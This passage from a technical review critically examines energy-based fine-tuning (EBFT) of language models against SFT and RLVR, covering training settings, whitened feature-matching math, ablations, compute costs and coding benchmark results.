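The table compares the EBFT and RLVR settings that Jelassi and colleagues report.

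| Setting | EBFT, coding | EBFT, translation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest input text | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,024-token prompt |
| Completion length | 8 tokens | 4 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
| Stride | 8 | 2 | None |
| Samples per context | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Texts or prompts per batch | 16 | 16 | 32 or 64 for coding, 128 or 256 for translation |

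For translation, the stride is shorter than the completions, so neighbouring rollouts overlap and most reference tokens appear in two reference completions. The weight γ on the optional cross-entropy term was 0, 0.03 or 0.1.

These settings explain why the researchers call the signal dense. RLVR gives one score to a whole program, which may be hundreds of tokens long. EBFT scores every eight-token rollout separately, and a full training text yields 508 rollouts. All eight tokens in a rollout share one reward, which does not distinguish between their individual contributions. Cross-entropy is denser than EBFT because it provides a target for every token.

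The sampling temperature of 0.6 complicates the theory slightly, because the samples come from a sharpened version of the model. If training made this sharpened version match the references perfectly in the one-token example, the model's raw probabilities would be about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, flatter than the reference mix of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The evaluations with several samples also use a temperature of 0.6, so EBFT trains the model at the temperature used to test it. RLVR trains at 1.0 but is also tested at 0.6 in these evaluations, which may or may not put it at a disadvantage.

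The paper gives inconsistent training lengths. The text says that all methods train for two epochs (passes over the data), with warm-started runs using one epoch of SFT followed by one of EBFT or RLVR. But the lists of settings give one epoch for EBFT and RLVR and five for the SFT baseline.

### Training inside an eight-token window

EBFT is motivated by the tendency of models to drift when they continue their own text. Yet every EBFT rollout in the coding experiments starts from reference text and stops after eight tokens, so a sampled token follows at most seven of the model's own tokens, and 3.5 on average. By comparison, when a model writes a 300-token program for a user, the last token follows 299 of its own tokens.

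If completions were a single token long, the model would never condition on its own text, and EBFT would be teacher forcing with a different loss. Eight-token completions are a modest step away from that, because the model generates eight tokens on its own before the next context returns it to the reference text. If it misnames a variable in line two of a program, EBFT can penalise the mistake and perhaps train a recovery over the next few tokens, but it never trains the model to write line ten after its own mistake in line two.

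Braverman and colleagues describe an imaginary model that has a 1-in-700 chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. It illustrates how much a short window can miss. Suppose that each word is one token, that switched text lies at a distance of 1 from normal text in feature space, and that all other text matches the references. The feature-matching loss is then the square of the share of rollouts that have switched. After eight tokens that share is 1.1% and the loss is 0.00013, so an eight-token loss detects this fault little better than cross-entropy does. After 700 tokens the share is 63% and the loss is 0.40, about 3,000 times as much.

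Long-range drift starts with local errors, so a method that makes these errors rarer will also improve long texts. Halving the chance of a switch, for example, would cut the share of ruined 700-token texts from 63% to 39%. The short window therefore does not rule out long-range gains, but they have to come from better local behaviour.

EBFT keeps its advantage over SFT in conditional loss on completions much longer than the eight tokens used in training. Jelassi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method improves calibration in general, not just at the training length.

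RLVR trained the model on whole answers of up to 1,024 tokens. This gave the model far more training in continuing its own text, but it ended with a higher feature-matching loss than the untrained base model. Long rollouts are evidently not enough to bring a model's text closer to the references. What the reward measures matters more than rollout length, at least on this loss.

I would not lean on the length curves too heavily, however.

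These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one dataset, and the loss favours EBFT because it uses the kind of features EBFT trains on. EBFT also beats SFT on coding benchmarks, which are a more independent check because the model writes a whole program from the prompt and the program is tested with unit tests.

Neither kind of evidence isolates the effect of the window. Jelassi and colleagues name short rollouts as a limitation, but they do not compare completion lengths on the same task. A run with one-token completions would be especially useful, because if it did as well as the eight-token runs, the gains would come from the features and the form of the loss, and little from training on the model's own text.

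Longer rollouts require another call to the model for each extra token, and they make the target noisier because the variance V grows with length. Four samples and one reference might give very little information about how a 500-token answer should change.

In Axolotl's structured mode, described in the guide *EBFT Training*, the model writes a full completion from the prompt, with no prefix taken from the reference answer. Each prompt therefore provides only one context, while the strided method would get many from it. The example configuration limits completions to 256 tokens, and by default the software also caps each one at 1.5 times the length of its reference. The guide gives no benchmark results for either mode.

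### What an epoch costs

For the coding task with prompts and reference solutions, Jelassi and colleagues report these times for one pass over the data:

| Method | Time per epoch | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 hours | One 80 GB H100 | 0.5 |
| RLVR | About 28 hours | Two 80 GB H100s | About 56 |
| EBFT | About 36 hours | H100s, number not given | 36 if one, 72 if two |

EBFT would use about a third less computing time than RLVR if it ran on one GPU and about a third more if it ran on two, but the number of GPUs it used is missing.

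The EBFT code could also be more efficient. The RLVR runs used vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, and the EBFT runs did not. In the 12-token illustration, the mask grows from 8 × 8 in the first call to 14 × 14 in the fourth, which suggests that each call processes the whole input again. If the real runs work this way, storing earlier results would cut the number of tokens processed during sampling to about a sixth for a full text. EBFT also needs extra memory because the frozen feature network is a second copy of the model. Axolotl avoids the copy when it trains only a small set of added weights, because switching those off recovers the original model.

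No plausible speed-up would make EBFT nearly as fast as SFT. Even on one GPU, an EBFT epoch takes 72 times as long. The researchers say that they trained on subsets of the data to compare methods "under a fixed compute budget", but equal numbers of epochs require very different amounts of computing. In the time EBFT needs for its 100,000 coding examples, SFT could process 7.2 million. When reference text is plentiful, a fairer comparison would therefore give SFT much more data, which the paper does not do. EBFT makes most sense when good references are scarce and computing time is plentiful. Some developers evidently accept the extra computing time, since Lara and Domingo-Enrich report that Microsoft already uses the method internally to fine-tune models.

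## The frozen feature network and the whitening of its features

EBFT keeps its feature network frozen so that a given text has the same features throughout training. If the network changed along with the model, the loss could fall because the features had changed, even if the text had not improved.

Jelassi and colleagues compute the features of a completion in three steps:

1. They append the completion to its context and run the feature network over the whole text.
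2. At the last token, they read off the activations of the layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network.
3. They scale each layer's activations to length 1 and join the three lists into one.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in most of the coding experiments, has 28 layers with 1,536 activations per token in each. A feature vector concatenates the activations from three of these layers, so it contains 4,608 numbers. Each layer's activations are scaled to unit length, so the dot product of two feature vectors is the sum of three cosine similarities, one per layer. Without the scaling, layers with larger activations would count for more.

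### The choice of layers and position

Jelassi and colleagues briefly justify the three depths by saying that early layers hold low-level information, the final layers are biased towards predicting the next token, and the middle layers carry meaning and structure.

Other research supports avoiding the final layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on MTEB, a benchmark of tasks that use numerical representations of text. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) tested how well one model's activations for a sentence predict another model's activations for its translation. When Llama 3 8B processed English and DeepSeek-V3 processed Hungarian, the central layers predicted best and the first layers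 predicted very poorly.

The case for the 25% layer is weaker if the aim is to capture meaning. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding vocabulary and other surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. By that account, the three depths together capture several of these kinds of information. The EBFT experiments do not compare different depths, so the evidence for this choice of layers comes from other work.

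The last token is a natural position to use. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole completion. But those activations also depend heavily on which token comes last, and an eight-token completion often stops in the middle of a line. A sample with the same code as the reference, shifted by one token, ends on a different token and may have quite different features.

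Mean pooling, which averages the activations over all positions, is less sensitive to the stopping point. But if the average includes a 500-token context, an eight-token completion makes up only 1.6% of it. The guide *EBFT Training* offers this average, one that leaves out the context, and an option that joins the activations from three positions in the text. One can also keep a separate feature vector for each token, which worked better than whole-sequence features for the text-diffusion models in *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

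### From cross-entropy to the whitened loss

A few directions within a layer can still dominate the loss even when the three layers have equal weight. If one feature's range is a hundred times larger than another's, the same relative error in its mean adds ten thousand times as much to the loss.

Whitening evens this out. For a given context, let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the features, whose entries are the average products of pairs of features over the model's completions. Multiplying each feature vector by Σ^(−1/2) gives whitened features, whose average squared size is 1 in every direction. With μ and m again standing for the mean features of the references and of the model's completions, the whitened loss for the context is

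(μ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − m).

Jelassi and colleagues derive this formula from cross-entropy in two steps. Write p for the reference probability of a completion, q for the model's probability, and u for the ratio p/q. The KL divergence that cross-entropy training minimises is the average of u log u over the model's completions. When u is close to 1,

u log u ≈ (u − 1) + ½(u − 1)².

The first part averages to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The second part averages to half the chi-squared divergence, which is

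χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q, summed over all completions.

In the one-token example, the references have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model has 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Then χ² = 0.04/0.8 + 0.0225/0.15 + 0.0025/0.05 = 0.25. Half of this, 0.125, approximates the KL divergence of 0.105. For a closer model, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, the two numbers are 0.0061 and 0.0059. The approximation fails when the model almost never produces something that the references contain. With model probabilities of 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001, half of χ² is 4.95 and the KL divergence is 0.41.

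The second step expresses χ² as the result of a search. Take any function f that assigns a number to each completion, and compute

2(average of f over references − average of f over model completions) − average of f² over model completions.

The highest value any f can reach is χ², and the function that reaches it is u − 1. In the example, f is −0.25 for A and 1 for both B and C. The averages of f differ by 0.25 and the average of f² is 0.25, so the total is 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals χ².

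If we restrict the search to weighted sums of the features, f = w·φ, the expression becomes 2w·(μ − m) − wᵀΣw. Its maximum, reached at w = Σ⁻¹(μ − m), is the whitened loss. Since this search covers fewer functions, the whitened loss cannot exceed χ². The two are equal with one-hot features, because a weighted sum of one-hot features can be any function. Whitening adds no information to the features, so two distributions with the same mean features still have a whitened loss of zero.

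### What exact whitening would do

Whitening corrects a weakness of plain one-hot matching, which barely penalises a model for dropping a rare token. Dividing each squared error by the model's probability restores a large penalty for that omission.

With one-hot features, exact whitening gives the same update as cross-entropy, multiplied by two. Σ depends on the model's weights, so a full gradient would include its changes, but EBFT holds Σ fixed when it computes an update. The average reward of a completion is then 2(p/q − 1). In the one-token example, the pushes on the logits of A, B and C are −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, exactly twice the pushes from cross-entropy. The factor of two holds for any model and reference probabilities.

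Exact whitening also undoes any rescaling of the features, including the rescaling that the case for feature matching relied on. In the earlier example of three correct answers and a broken program, shrinking the correct answers' features reversed the ranking that cross-entropy gives. With whitening, the loss is 9.4 for the model that nearly always gives A and 0.11 for the model that writes broken code, so the ranking is the same as under cross-entropy.

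Features can still matter after exact whitening because they determine which differences between completions a weighted sum of them can express. But the distance the network puts between two correct programs no longer matters in itself.

### Four samples in 4,608 dimensions

EBFT estimates the matrix Σ for each context from the four samples. A matrix built from four vectors spans at most four of the 4,608 dimensions, so the estimate is zero along all the others and has no inverse.

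Jelassi and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix along the directions that the samples span and discards any part of the reference's features outside that span. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026), a study of image models, instead adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before inverting, so directions without measured variation keep a finite weight.

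The pseudoinverse drastically changes the diversity term, as Jelassi and colleagues show in a lemma. Whitening scales the four sample vectors so that their average squared size is 1 in every direction they span. If the samples are all different, they span four dimensions, and four vectors can meet this condition only if they are at right angles to one another. Their dot products are therefore zero, even if the original features had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

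Only identical samples keep a positive dot product. If k of the n samples are identical, the diversity term for each of them is 2(1 − 1/k)/(1 − 1/n). For four samples this gives:

| Number of identical samples | Diversity term for each |
|---|---|
| 1 (no duplicate) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2 |

Two programs that differ only in a variable name thus receive no more penalty than two that use different algorithms. This half of the reward uses the feature network only to identify which samples are identical.

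### The normalised alignment term

The pseudoinverse initially made the alignment term too small. Four samples span so little of the feature space that most of the reference can lie outside their span. A random direction in 4,608 dimensions would have less than 0.1% of its squared length inside a given four-dimensional subspace. More of the reference lies within the span because it shares its context with the samples, but Jelassi and colleagues found that training mainly taught the model to avoid duplicates and improved benchmark results only moderately.

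They tried three ways of rescaling. The best one, used in all the reported whitening runs, replaces the dot product in the alignment term with twice the cosine similarity between the whitened sample and the whitened reference. The diversity term is the same as in the table.

The result has a simple interpretation. Let x₁ to x₄ be the weights that bring a weighted sum of the four samples' original feature vectors as close as possible to the reference's features. They are the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares regression. If the samples are all different, the alignment term for sample j is

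2xⱼ / √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²).

For example, suppose all feature vectors have length 1. Samples 1 and 2 are close variants, with a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs of samples have a similarity of zero. The samples' similarities to the reference are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

Samples 3 and 4 have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1. For samples 1 and 2 the regression has to divide the credit:

x₁ = (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.895

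x₂ = (0.7 − 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.9²) = −0.105.

The square root in the formula is 0.955, which gives the alignment terms in the table. The last two columns show each sample's reward minus the corrected baseline. A positive value raises the sample's probability.

| Sample | Similarity to reference | Whitened alignment term | Net reward without whitening | Net reward with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
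| 1 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.40 | −0.55 |

Sample 2 resembles the reference more than samples 3 and 4 do, yet the whitened update lowers its probability the most, because sample 1 already accounts for nearly everything that sample 2 shares with the reference. If the reference were slightly closer to sample 2, the update would lower the probability of sample 1 the most instead. The alignment term therefore restores some pressure towards variety, since credit given to one sample leaves less for close variants of it.

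That competition magnifies small differences. The difference between x₁ and x₂ equals the difference between their similarities to the reference, divided by one minus their similarity to each other. The magnification is tenfold at a similarity of 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. This helps the model learn from samples that are nearly alike if the feature network's fine distinctions are meaningful, but it amplifies noise if they are accidental.

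Normalisation also removes any measure of how good the samples are overall. When the four samples differ, the squares of their alignment terms always add up to 4, so a context in which every sample is poor can produce as large an update as one in which every sample is excellent.

### When a sample matches the reference exactly

If one sample is identical to the reference, its coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. Its alignment term is then 2, and every other sample's is 0, however well it paraphrases the reference. In that context, the reward is just an exact-match check plus a penalty for duplicates.

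Exact matches are probably common with eight-token completions. In the paper's main results, the base model's cross-entropy on held-out coding data is 0.338 per token, so the typical probability of an eight-token reference is exp(−8 × 0.338), or about 7%. The probability is much higher for predictable stretches of code, and sampling at a temperature of 0.6 generally raises it further. In translation, the completions are only four tokens long, but individual words are harder to predict.

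The baseline also has a problem when samples repeat. In the earlier example, the reference is A and the samples are A, A, A and B. Without whitening, the corrected baseline left the model unchanged. With whitening, each A has a reward of 2 − 1.78 = 0.22 and B has a reward of 0. The published baseline formula gives 0.44 for each A and −0.67 for B. The net rewards are therefore −0.22 for each A and +0.67 for B, so the update favours B, the only sample that does not match the reference.

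This happens because the formula removes a sample's dot products from the diversity terms of the others but keeps a whitening matrix that still includes that sample. The effect does not average out over many references. Suppose there are two possible answers, with one-hot features, and the references are split 90% to 10%. At a sampling temperature of 1, the plain method correctly settles at 90% and 10%, but the whitened formulas settle at 80% and 20%. The distortion makes the model's answers too varied. Greedy decoding would hide it, since the more common answer remains the most likely, and the optional cross-entropy term would counteract it. Whether the reported runs have this bias depends on whether their code follows the published formulas.

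Axolotl computes the reward in yet another way. According to *EBFT Training*, its whitening is off by default. When a user turns it on, the software scales the matrix differently from the paper. If it computes the matrix from the four samples for one prompt, the diversity term is 0.33 for a pair of duplicates and 0.5 when all four are identical, a quarter of the paper's values. The alignment term is a cosine similarity, so it does not shrink.

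### The distance from the stated loss

The whitened reward differs from the whitened loss in several ways. EBFT ignores how Σ changes with the model, estimates Σ from the same four samples it scores, drops the part of the reference outside their span, and rescales the alignment term but not the diversity term.

Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge the consequence in an appendix: with whitening, "we are not explicitly minimizing a particular loss function". As a substitute they track the average alignment term minus half the average diversity term, and call this the feature-matching loss with whitening. (As printed, the quantity goes up when the samples get closer to the reference, so a loss would need the opposite sign.)

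This weakens the link between the theory and the experiments. The chi-squared argument applies to a loss whitened with the full matrix, but the experiments used a reward computed from four regression coefficients. Jelassi and colleagues attribute EBFT's low cross-entropy to the chi-squared connection, which the derivation does not establish for that reward.

The measurements provide better support. The main comparisons use the plain feature-matching loss, without whitening, because it follows cross-entropy more closely. EBFT lowers this loss on held-out data even though its reward does not give the loss's exact gradient. The procedure evidently moves the model in roughly the intended direction, though the derivation only partly explains why.

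### Which parts of the feature network matter

Jelassi and colleagues tested four changes to the standard design. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without the cross-entropy term on the coding data with prompts and reference solutions, and tracked cross-entropy, the plain feature-matching loss and accuracy on the HumanEval programming benchmark. They present the results as training curves and give no exact scores in the text.

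| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling in place of the last token | Among the two largest declines |
| No whitening | Among the two largest declines |
| Random weights in the feature network | A modest decline |
| A frozen 7B model as the feature network | About the same as the 1.5B copy |

Including the context in the average would easily explain the decline with mean pooling, but the paper does not specify whether the average included it. An average over the completion alone might do better.

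The benefit of whitening is more surprising, given how much information it discards. Whitening may help by making contexts contribute more evenly to the update. Without it, four samples that share most of their activations get nearly equal rewards, so the update from their context is small. Whitening enlarges the differences between the samples. The optimiser, Adam, already compensates for the overall size of the gradient, but it cannot correct an imbalance between contexts within a batch.

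The result for the 7B network is also consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B supplies 10,752 features instead of 4,608, but the whitened reward reduces either set to coefficients for the same four samples. A larger network can help only by changing those coefficients, and it cannot affect the penalty for duplicates or the reward for an exact match. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that a larger feature network alone brings no further gains. The result could differ with many more samples per context or a regularised inverse.

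### Is the signal semantic?

Replacing the feature network with an untrained one caused only a modest decline. If the meaning of the text were the main source of the gains, this change should have removed most of them. The paper's abstract, however, describes the feedback as dense and semantic, and Jelassi and colleagues write in their blog post that the alignment term pushes the model "toward semantically faithful outputs".

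A transformer with random weights still has some use as a feature map. It carries each token's embedding up through the layers and mixes in some information from earlier tokens. Identical texts have identical features, and texts that share tokens, especially at the end, tend to have similar ones. Feature matching with a random network can therefore still reward exact matches, penalise duplicates and favour samples whose wording overlaps with the reference. However, the network cannot place `max(numbers)` near `sorted(numbers)[-1]` on the basis that both return the same value.

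The ablation therefore suggests that much of EBFT's gain on this coding task comes from comparing the model's own short samples with reference text, using almost any reasonable measure of similarity. Pretrained features add to this gain, and their contribution may well be semantic, but they do not appear to be its main source. Jelassi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the weights, calling pretrained representations "helpful but not essential", but they do not revise their description of the signal.

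The evidence comes from one small model and one task. Python may be unusually favourable to random features because its syntax is rigid and the next eight tokens often have only a few sensible forms. Translation allows more paraphrases, so a network that has learned which words have the same meaning might matter more there.

The ablation also left whitening on, so the random network kept the parts of the reward that need no understanding of the text. Comparing random and pretrained weights without whitening would show more clearly what the activations contribute. A simpler test would drop the feature network and reward the same eight-token samples for exact matches or shared tokens. If training with this reward came close to EBFT's accuracy, developers could save the memory and computing time that the second network requires.

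## Accuracy on coding benchmarks

Programming gives EBFT its clearest test, because unit tests can decide whether a finished answer works. Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on two collections of Python text:

- 100,000 examples from OpenCodeInstruct. Each has a task in plain language, a reference solution and unit tests, so all three methods can train on it.
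- 40,000 files from SwallowCode, with no instructions and no tests. RLVR cannot run on these, which leaves EBFT and SFT.

The paper calls the second collection, SwallowCode, raw code, although its makers had already used a language model to clean up and rewrite files from public repositories.

On OpenCodeInstruct, SFT and EBFT learn from the reference solutions. RLVR uses the tasks and their tests, rewarding a program only if it passes every test, and uses the reference solutions only if it starts from an SFT checkpoint. The claim that EBFT works without a correctness signal therefore needs qualification, because EBFT runs no tests but a working solution carries a lot of information about what is correct. OpenCodeInstruct also records how well its solutions did on the tests, as shown by the loading code that the developer winglian (2026), in *EBFT*, added to the Axolotl toolkit. Jelassi and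 colleagues do not report whether they used those scores to choose their examples.

They evaluated the trained models on three benchmarks:

- HumanEval has 164 Python functions for the model to complete from a signature and a description.
- MBPP has short tasks in basic Python. The published greedy scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 257, the size of its hand-checked test set.
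- MultiPL-E translates the HumanEval problems into other programming languages. Jelassi and colleagues used eight of them, including C++, Rust and Java. All the training data is in Python, so this benchmark measures transfer.

These benchmarks are easy by 2026 standards. Leading models solve nearly all of HumanEval, and research on coding agents has moved on to faults in real software projects, as in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026). The older benchmarks are still useful for comparing training objectives on a small model that fails about half the problems.

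### Results with tests available

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the three benchmarks. A warm start replaces the first of two epochs with SFT.

| Model | Greedy | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.4 | 42.4 | 60.6 |
| One epoch of SFT (the warm start) | 48.3 | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 45.5 | 61.7 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 51.0 | 65.9 |
| EBFT after warm start | 53.4 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
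| RLVR | 53.5 | 51.0 | 66.0 |
| RLVR after warm start | 52.4 | 52.9 | 66.2 |

EBFT beats SFT by 6.5 points with greedy decoding and by 5.5 points on pass@1. It also beats RLVR by 1.3 points with greedy decoding, but the two tie on pass@1 when both start from the base model. RLVR with a warm start has the highest pass@1, 1.9 points above EBFT.

Pass@1 is steadier than greedy accuracy because it can average over many samples. Greedy decoding produces only one answer to each problem, so a single unlucky token can turn a success into a failure. Six of the seven models score higher with greedy decoding than on pass@1. The exception is RLVR after a warm start, and its low greedy score may be partly bad luck. Jelassi and colleagues discuss EBFT's greedy lead first, but the pass@1 scores are no reason to prefer EBFT to RLVR on accuracy.

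The separate benchmarks tell a more varied story. Each cell below gives the greedy score, then pass@1.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.8 / 32.4 | 59.9 / 51.4 | 50.6 / 43.3 |
| One epoch of SFT | 41.5 / 38.5 | 59.5 / 52.7 | 44.0 / 40.8 |
| SFT | 45.7 / 42.7 | 57.6 / 55.8 | 46.5 / 40.6 |
| EBFT | 49.4 / 44.8 | 65.0 / 60.3 | 52.4 / 48.8 |
| EBFT after warm start | 51.2 / 50.0 | 63.8 / 58.4 | 47.6 / 45.2 |
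| RLVR | 45.1 / 44.3 | 62.3 / 58.3 | 53.1 / 50.2 |
| RLVR after warm start | 48.2 / 51.6 | 60.7 / 59.6 | 48.4 / 47.5 |

When training starts from the base model, EBFT does better than RLVR on both Python benchmarks but worse on MultiPL-E by every measure. Jelassi and colleagues say in their blog post that EBFT generalises better to new conditions, and for programming they support this by comparing it with SFT on MultiPL-E. The comparison with RLVR on that benchmark is slight evidence against the claim.

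### Why SFT gains so little

SFT's average greedy score is no better than the base model's. It raises HumanEval by 11 points but lowers MBPP by 2 and MultiPL-E by 4. These two losses account for more than a third of EBFT's greedy lead over SFT, summed across the three benchmarks. On pass@1, SFT improves on the base model by 3 points overall and scores lower only on MultiPL-E.

SFT with a lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model's existing ability. The SFT runs used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while EBFT used 10⁻⁶. Learning rates are not directly comparable between the two methods, so this difference doesn't prove that the SFT rates were too high, but a sweep that included lower rates would have made the comparison fairer.

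The stopping point for SFT may also matter. In a side experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained on the task descriptions as well as the solutions. That version of SFT improved faster than EBFT at first and then quickly got worse. The main results use SFT on the solutions alone, which makes this decline less severe.

SFT has also produced weak results outside the EBFT study. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model on finished reference proofs of program correctness, and the model scored lower on both tasks tested than it had before training. The paper attributes this to finished proofs showing what success looks like but not what to try when an attempt fails.

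SFT can outperform reinforcement learning on other tasks. When Sagtani and Garg trained a model to diagnose failed training runs, SFT on perfect demonstrations did far better than GRPO started from the base model. EBFT's lead over SFT on short Python functions may not carry over to similar diagnostic tasks.

### How strong was the RLVR baseline?

Jelassi and colleagues ran RLVR with the GRPO code in OpenRLHF, an open-source training toolkit. They tried two batch sizes and kept the other settings fixed. A program was rewarded only if it passed every test, so one that passed nine tests out of ten received the same reward as one that did not run.

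More informative rewards can greatly improve accuracy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that counted the proof obligations a program satisfied. On writing verified code, the all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0% and the counting reward reached 93.5%. The gap was much smaller on repairing annotations, where the scores were 75.2% and 76.7%.

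*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* found a smaller effect on 270 held-out software issues. The initial SFT model solved 35.2% of them. Further training raised this to 39.6% using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, and to 43.0% using a fuller objective that also assigned credit to individual tokens.

Both studies involve agents and harder tasks, so their margins may not apply to HumanEval. They do show that EBFT equalled a basic version of RLVR. A developer who already has tests could probably improve on that version by giving partial credit, which takes little extra work when each task has several tests.

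### The effect of a warm start

Without a warm start, RLVR matches EBFT on coding pass@1. Adding a warm start slightly lowers RLVR's greedy average and raises its pass@1 by 1.9 points. These results do not support the claims by Jelassi and colleagues that RLVR "requires a warm-start to achieve competitive downstream performance" and that EBFT copes better with a weak starting model.

A warm start in fact changes both methods in much the same way:

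| Change in pass@1 from a warm start | HumanEval | MBPP | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBFT | +5.2 | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| RLVR | +7.3 | +1.3 | −2.7 |

The epoch of SFT probably causes the losses on MultiPL-E. It lowers the base model's greedy score from 50.6% to 44.0%. An epoch of EBFT after SFT raises the score to 47.6%, and an epoch of RLVR instead raises it to 48.4%, both still below the base model. Warm-started models also get one epoch of EBFT or RLVR instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

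RLVR needs a warm start mainly when every sample in a group tends to fail, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links to domains new to the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B already succeeds often enough at basic Python to avoid this problem. The base model solves about 61% of the benchmark problems in at least one of four attempts, and RLVR uses eight attempts at each training task. If the training tasks are about as hard as the benchmarks, most groups will contain at least one success.

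A fair test of robustness to weak models would need tasks that the base model nearly always fails. EBFT could still have an advantage there, because a sample can partly resemble the reference without passing any tests. On the paper's coding data, RLVR's cross-entropy, rather than its accuracy, is the clearest sign that it does worse without a warm start.

### Training on code without tests

EBFT's most distinctive result comes from SwallowCode, where RLVR has no reward to train on. The SwallowCode averages cover only HumanEval and MBPP, so they are not comparable with the earlier three-benchmark averages.

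| Model trained on SwallowCode | Greedy | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| SFT | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| EBFT after warm start | 53.6 | 51.4 |

EBFT leads SFT by 4.4 points with greedy decoding and 5.7 points on pass@1. Trained on 40,000 files of code, EBFT does about as well as RLVR trained from the base model on 100,000 OpenCodeInstruct tasks with tests. On the same two benchmarks, that RLVR model averages 53.7% with greedy decoding and 51.3% on pass@1. With a warm start, RLVR averages about 54.5% and 55.6%, and leads EBFT by about 3 points on pass@1.

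This is a strong practical argument for EBFT, since code without tests is far more plentiful than code with them. However, a closer average match to the reference features can't fully explain EBFT's gains. EBFT and SFT finish with almost the same feature-matching loss on held-out SwallowCode text (0.320 and 0.321), yet EBFT solves noticeably more problems.

One reason may again be that EBFT disturbs the base model less. SFT lowers the greedy score on MBPP from 59.9% to 55.6%, while EBFT raises it to 61.1%. Another may be that training on samples makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find occasionally. The base model's pass@4 on these two benchmarks is 59.6%, which is higher than any greedy average in the table, so the model could gain accuracy without learning to solve new problems.

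Accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP also levelled off while the losses on SwallowCode were still falling. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between code files and benchmark prompts. A falling loss on such text may therefore no longer mean that the model is improving at the task, so developers training on it should measure task accuracy directly.

### Larger models

Jelassi and colleagues also trained 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on OpenCodeInstruct, using each model's own frozen copy as the feature network. These runs had no cross-entropy term. The approximate greedy scores on HumanEval are:

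| Model size | Base | After EBFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35 | 49 | 14 |
| 3 billion | 37 | 60 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 55 | 69 | 14 |

The blog post describes the improvements as consistent, with "no sign of diminishing returns". EBFT raises accuracy at all three model sizes. It removes almost a third of the base model's failures at 7 billion parameters, compared with about a fifth at 1.5 billion.

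However, the researchers report no SFT or RLVR runs at the larger sizes. On the smallest model, SFT alone gained 11 points on HumanEval, which is most of what EBFT gained. The larger runs show that EBFT improves on a base model, but not whether it still outperforms SFT or matches RLVR. Models of 7 billion parameters are also small by current standards.

### What the models get wrong

In one published example, a HumanEval problem, the program must count how many times a substring occurs in a string, including overlaps. The string `aaaa`, for example, contains `aa` three times. EBFT's program searches for a match, moves forward by one character and searches again, so it finds all three. The base model's program uses Python's built-in `count` method, which ignores overlaps and returns two. The programs from SFT and RLVR skip past each entire match, so they also miss the overlaps.

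According to Jelassi and colleagues, SFT typically produces sensible code that misses a detail of the prompt, while RLVR typically produces plausible logic that doesn't run because it calls an undefined function or mixes prose with code. In the substring example, though, both make the same mistake. All four coding examples in the paper are problems that EBFT solved and the other models failed. EBFT fails about half of HumanEval, so a fair selection would include some problems that it failed and RLVR solved.

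Several of the other failures are formatting problems. In one, RLVR's logic is similar to that of EBFT's correct solution, but stray text stops the program from running. In another, SFT's answer breaks off in the middle of a function.

The benchmark scores suggest that such errors are common. With greedy decoding, the base model solves 50.6% of the MultiPL-E problems but only 34.8% of HumanEval, even though MultiPL-E consists of the same problems in other languages. A model that can solve a problem in Rust or Go can usually solve it in Python too. The most plausible explanation is that many of its Python answers fail because of how they are written out. The model may not stop after the function, or the two test programs may trim its output differently.

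If so, a good part of every method's gain on HumanEval comes from learning to produce a clean, runnable answer. This is useful but easier to learn than better programming, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by cleaning up the output. MBPP and MultiPL-E, where the base model starts higher, may better measure programming ability, and EBFT still beats SFT on both.

### Chance and the choice of runs

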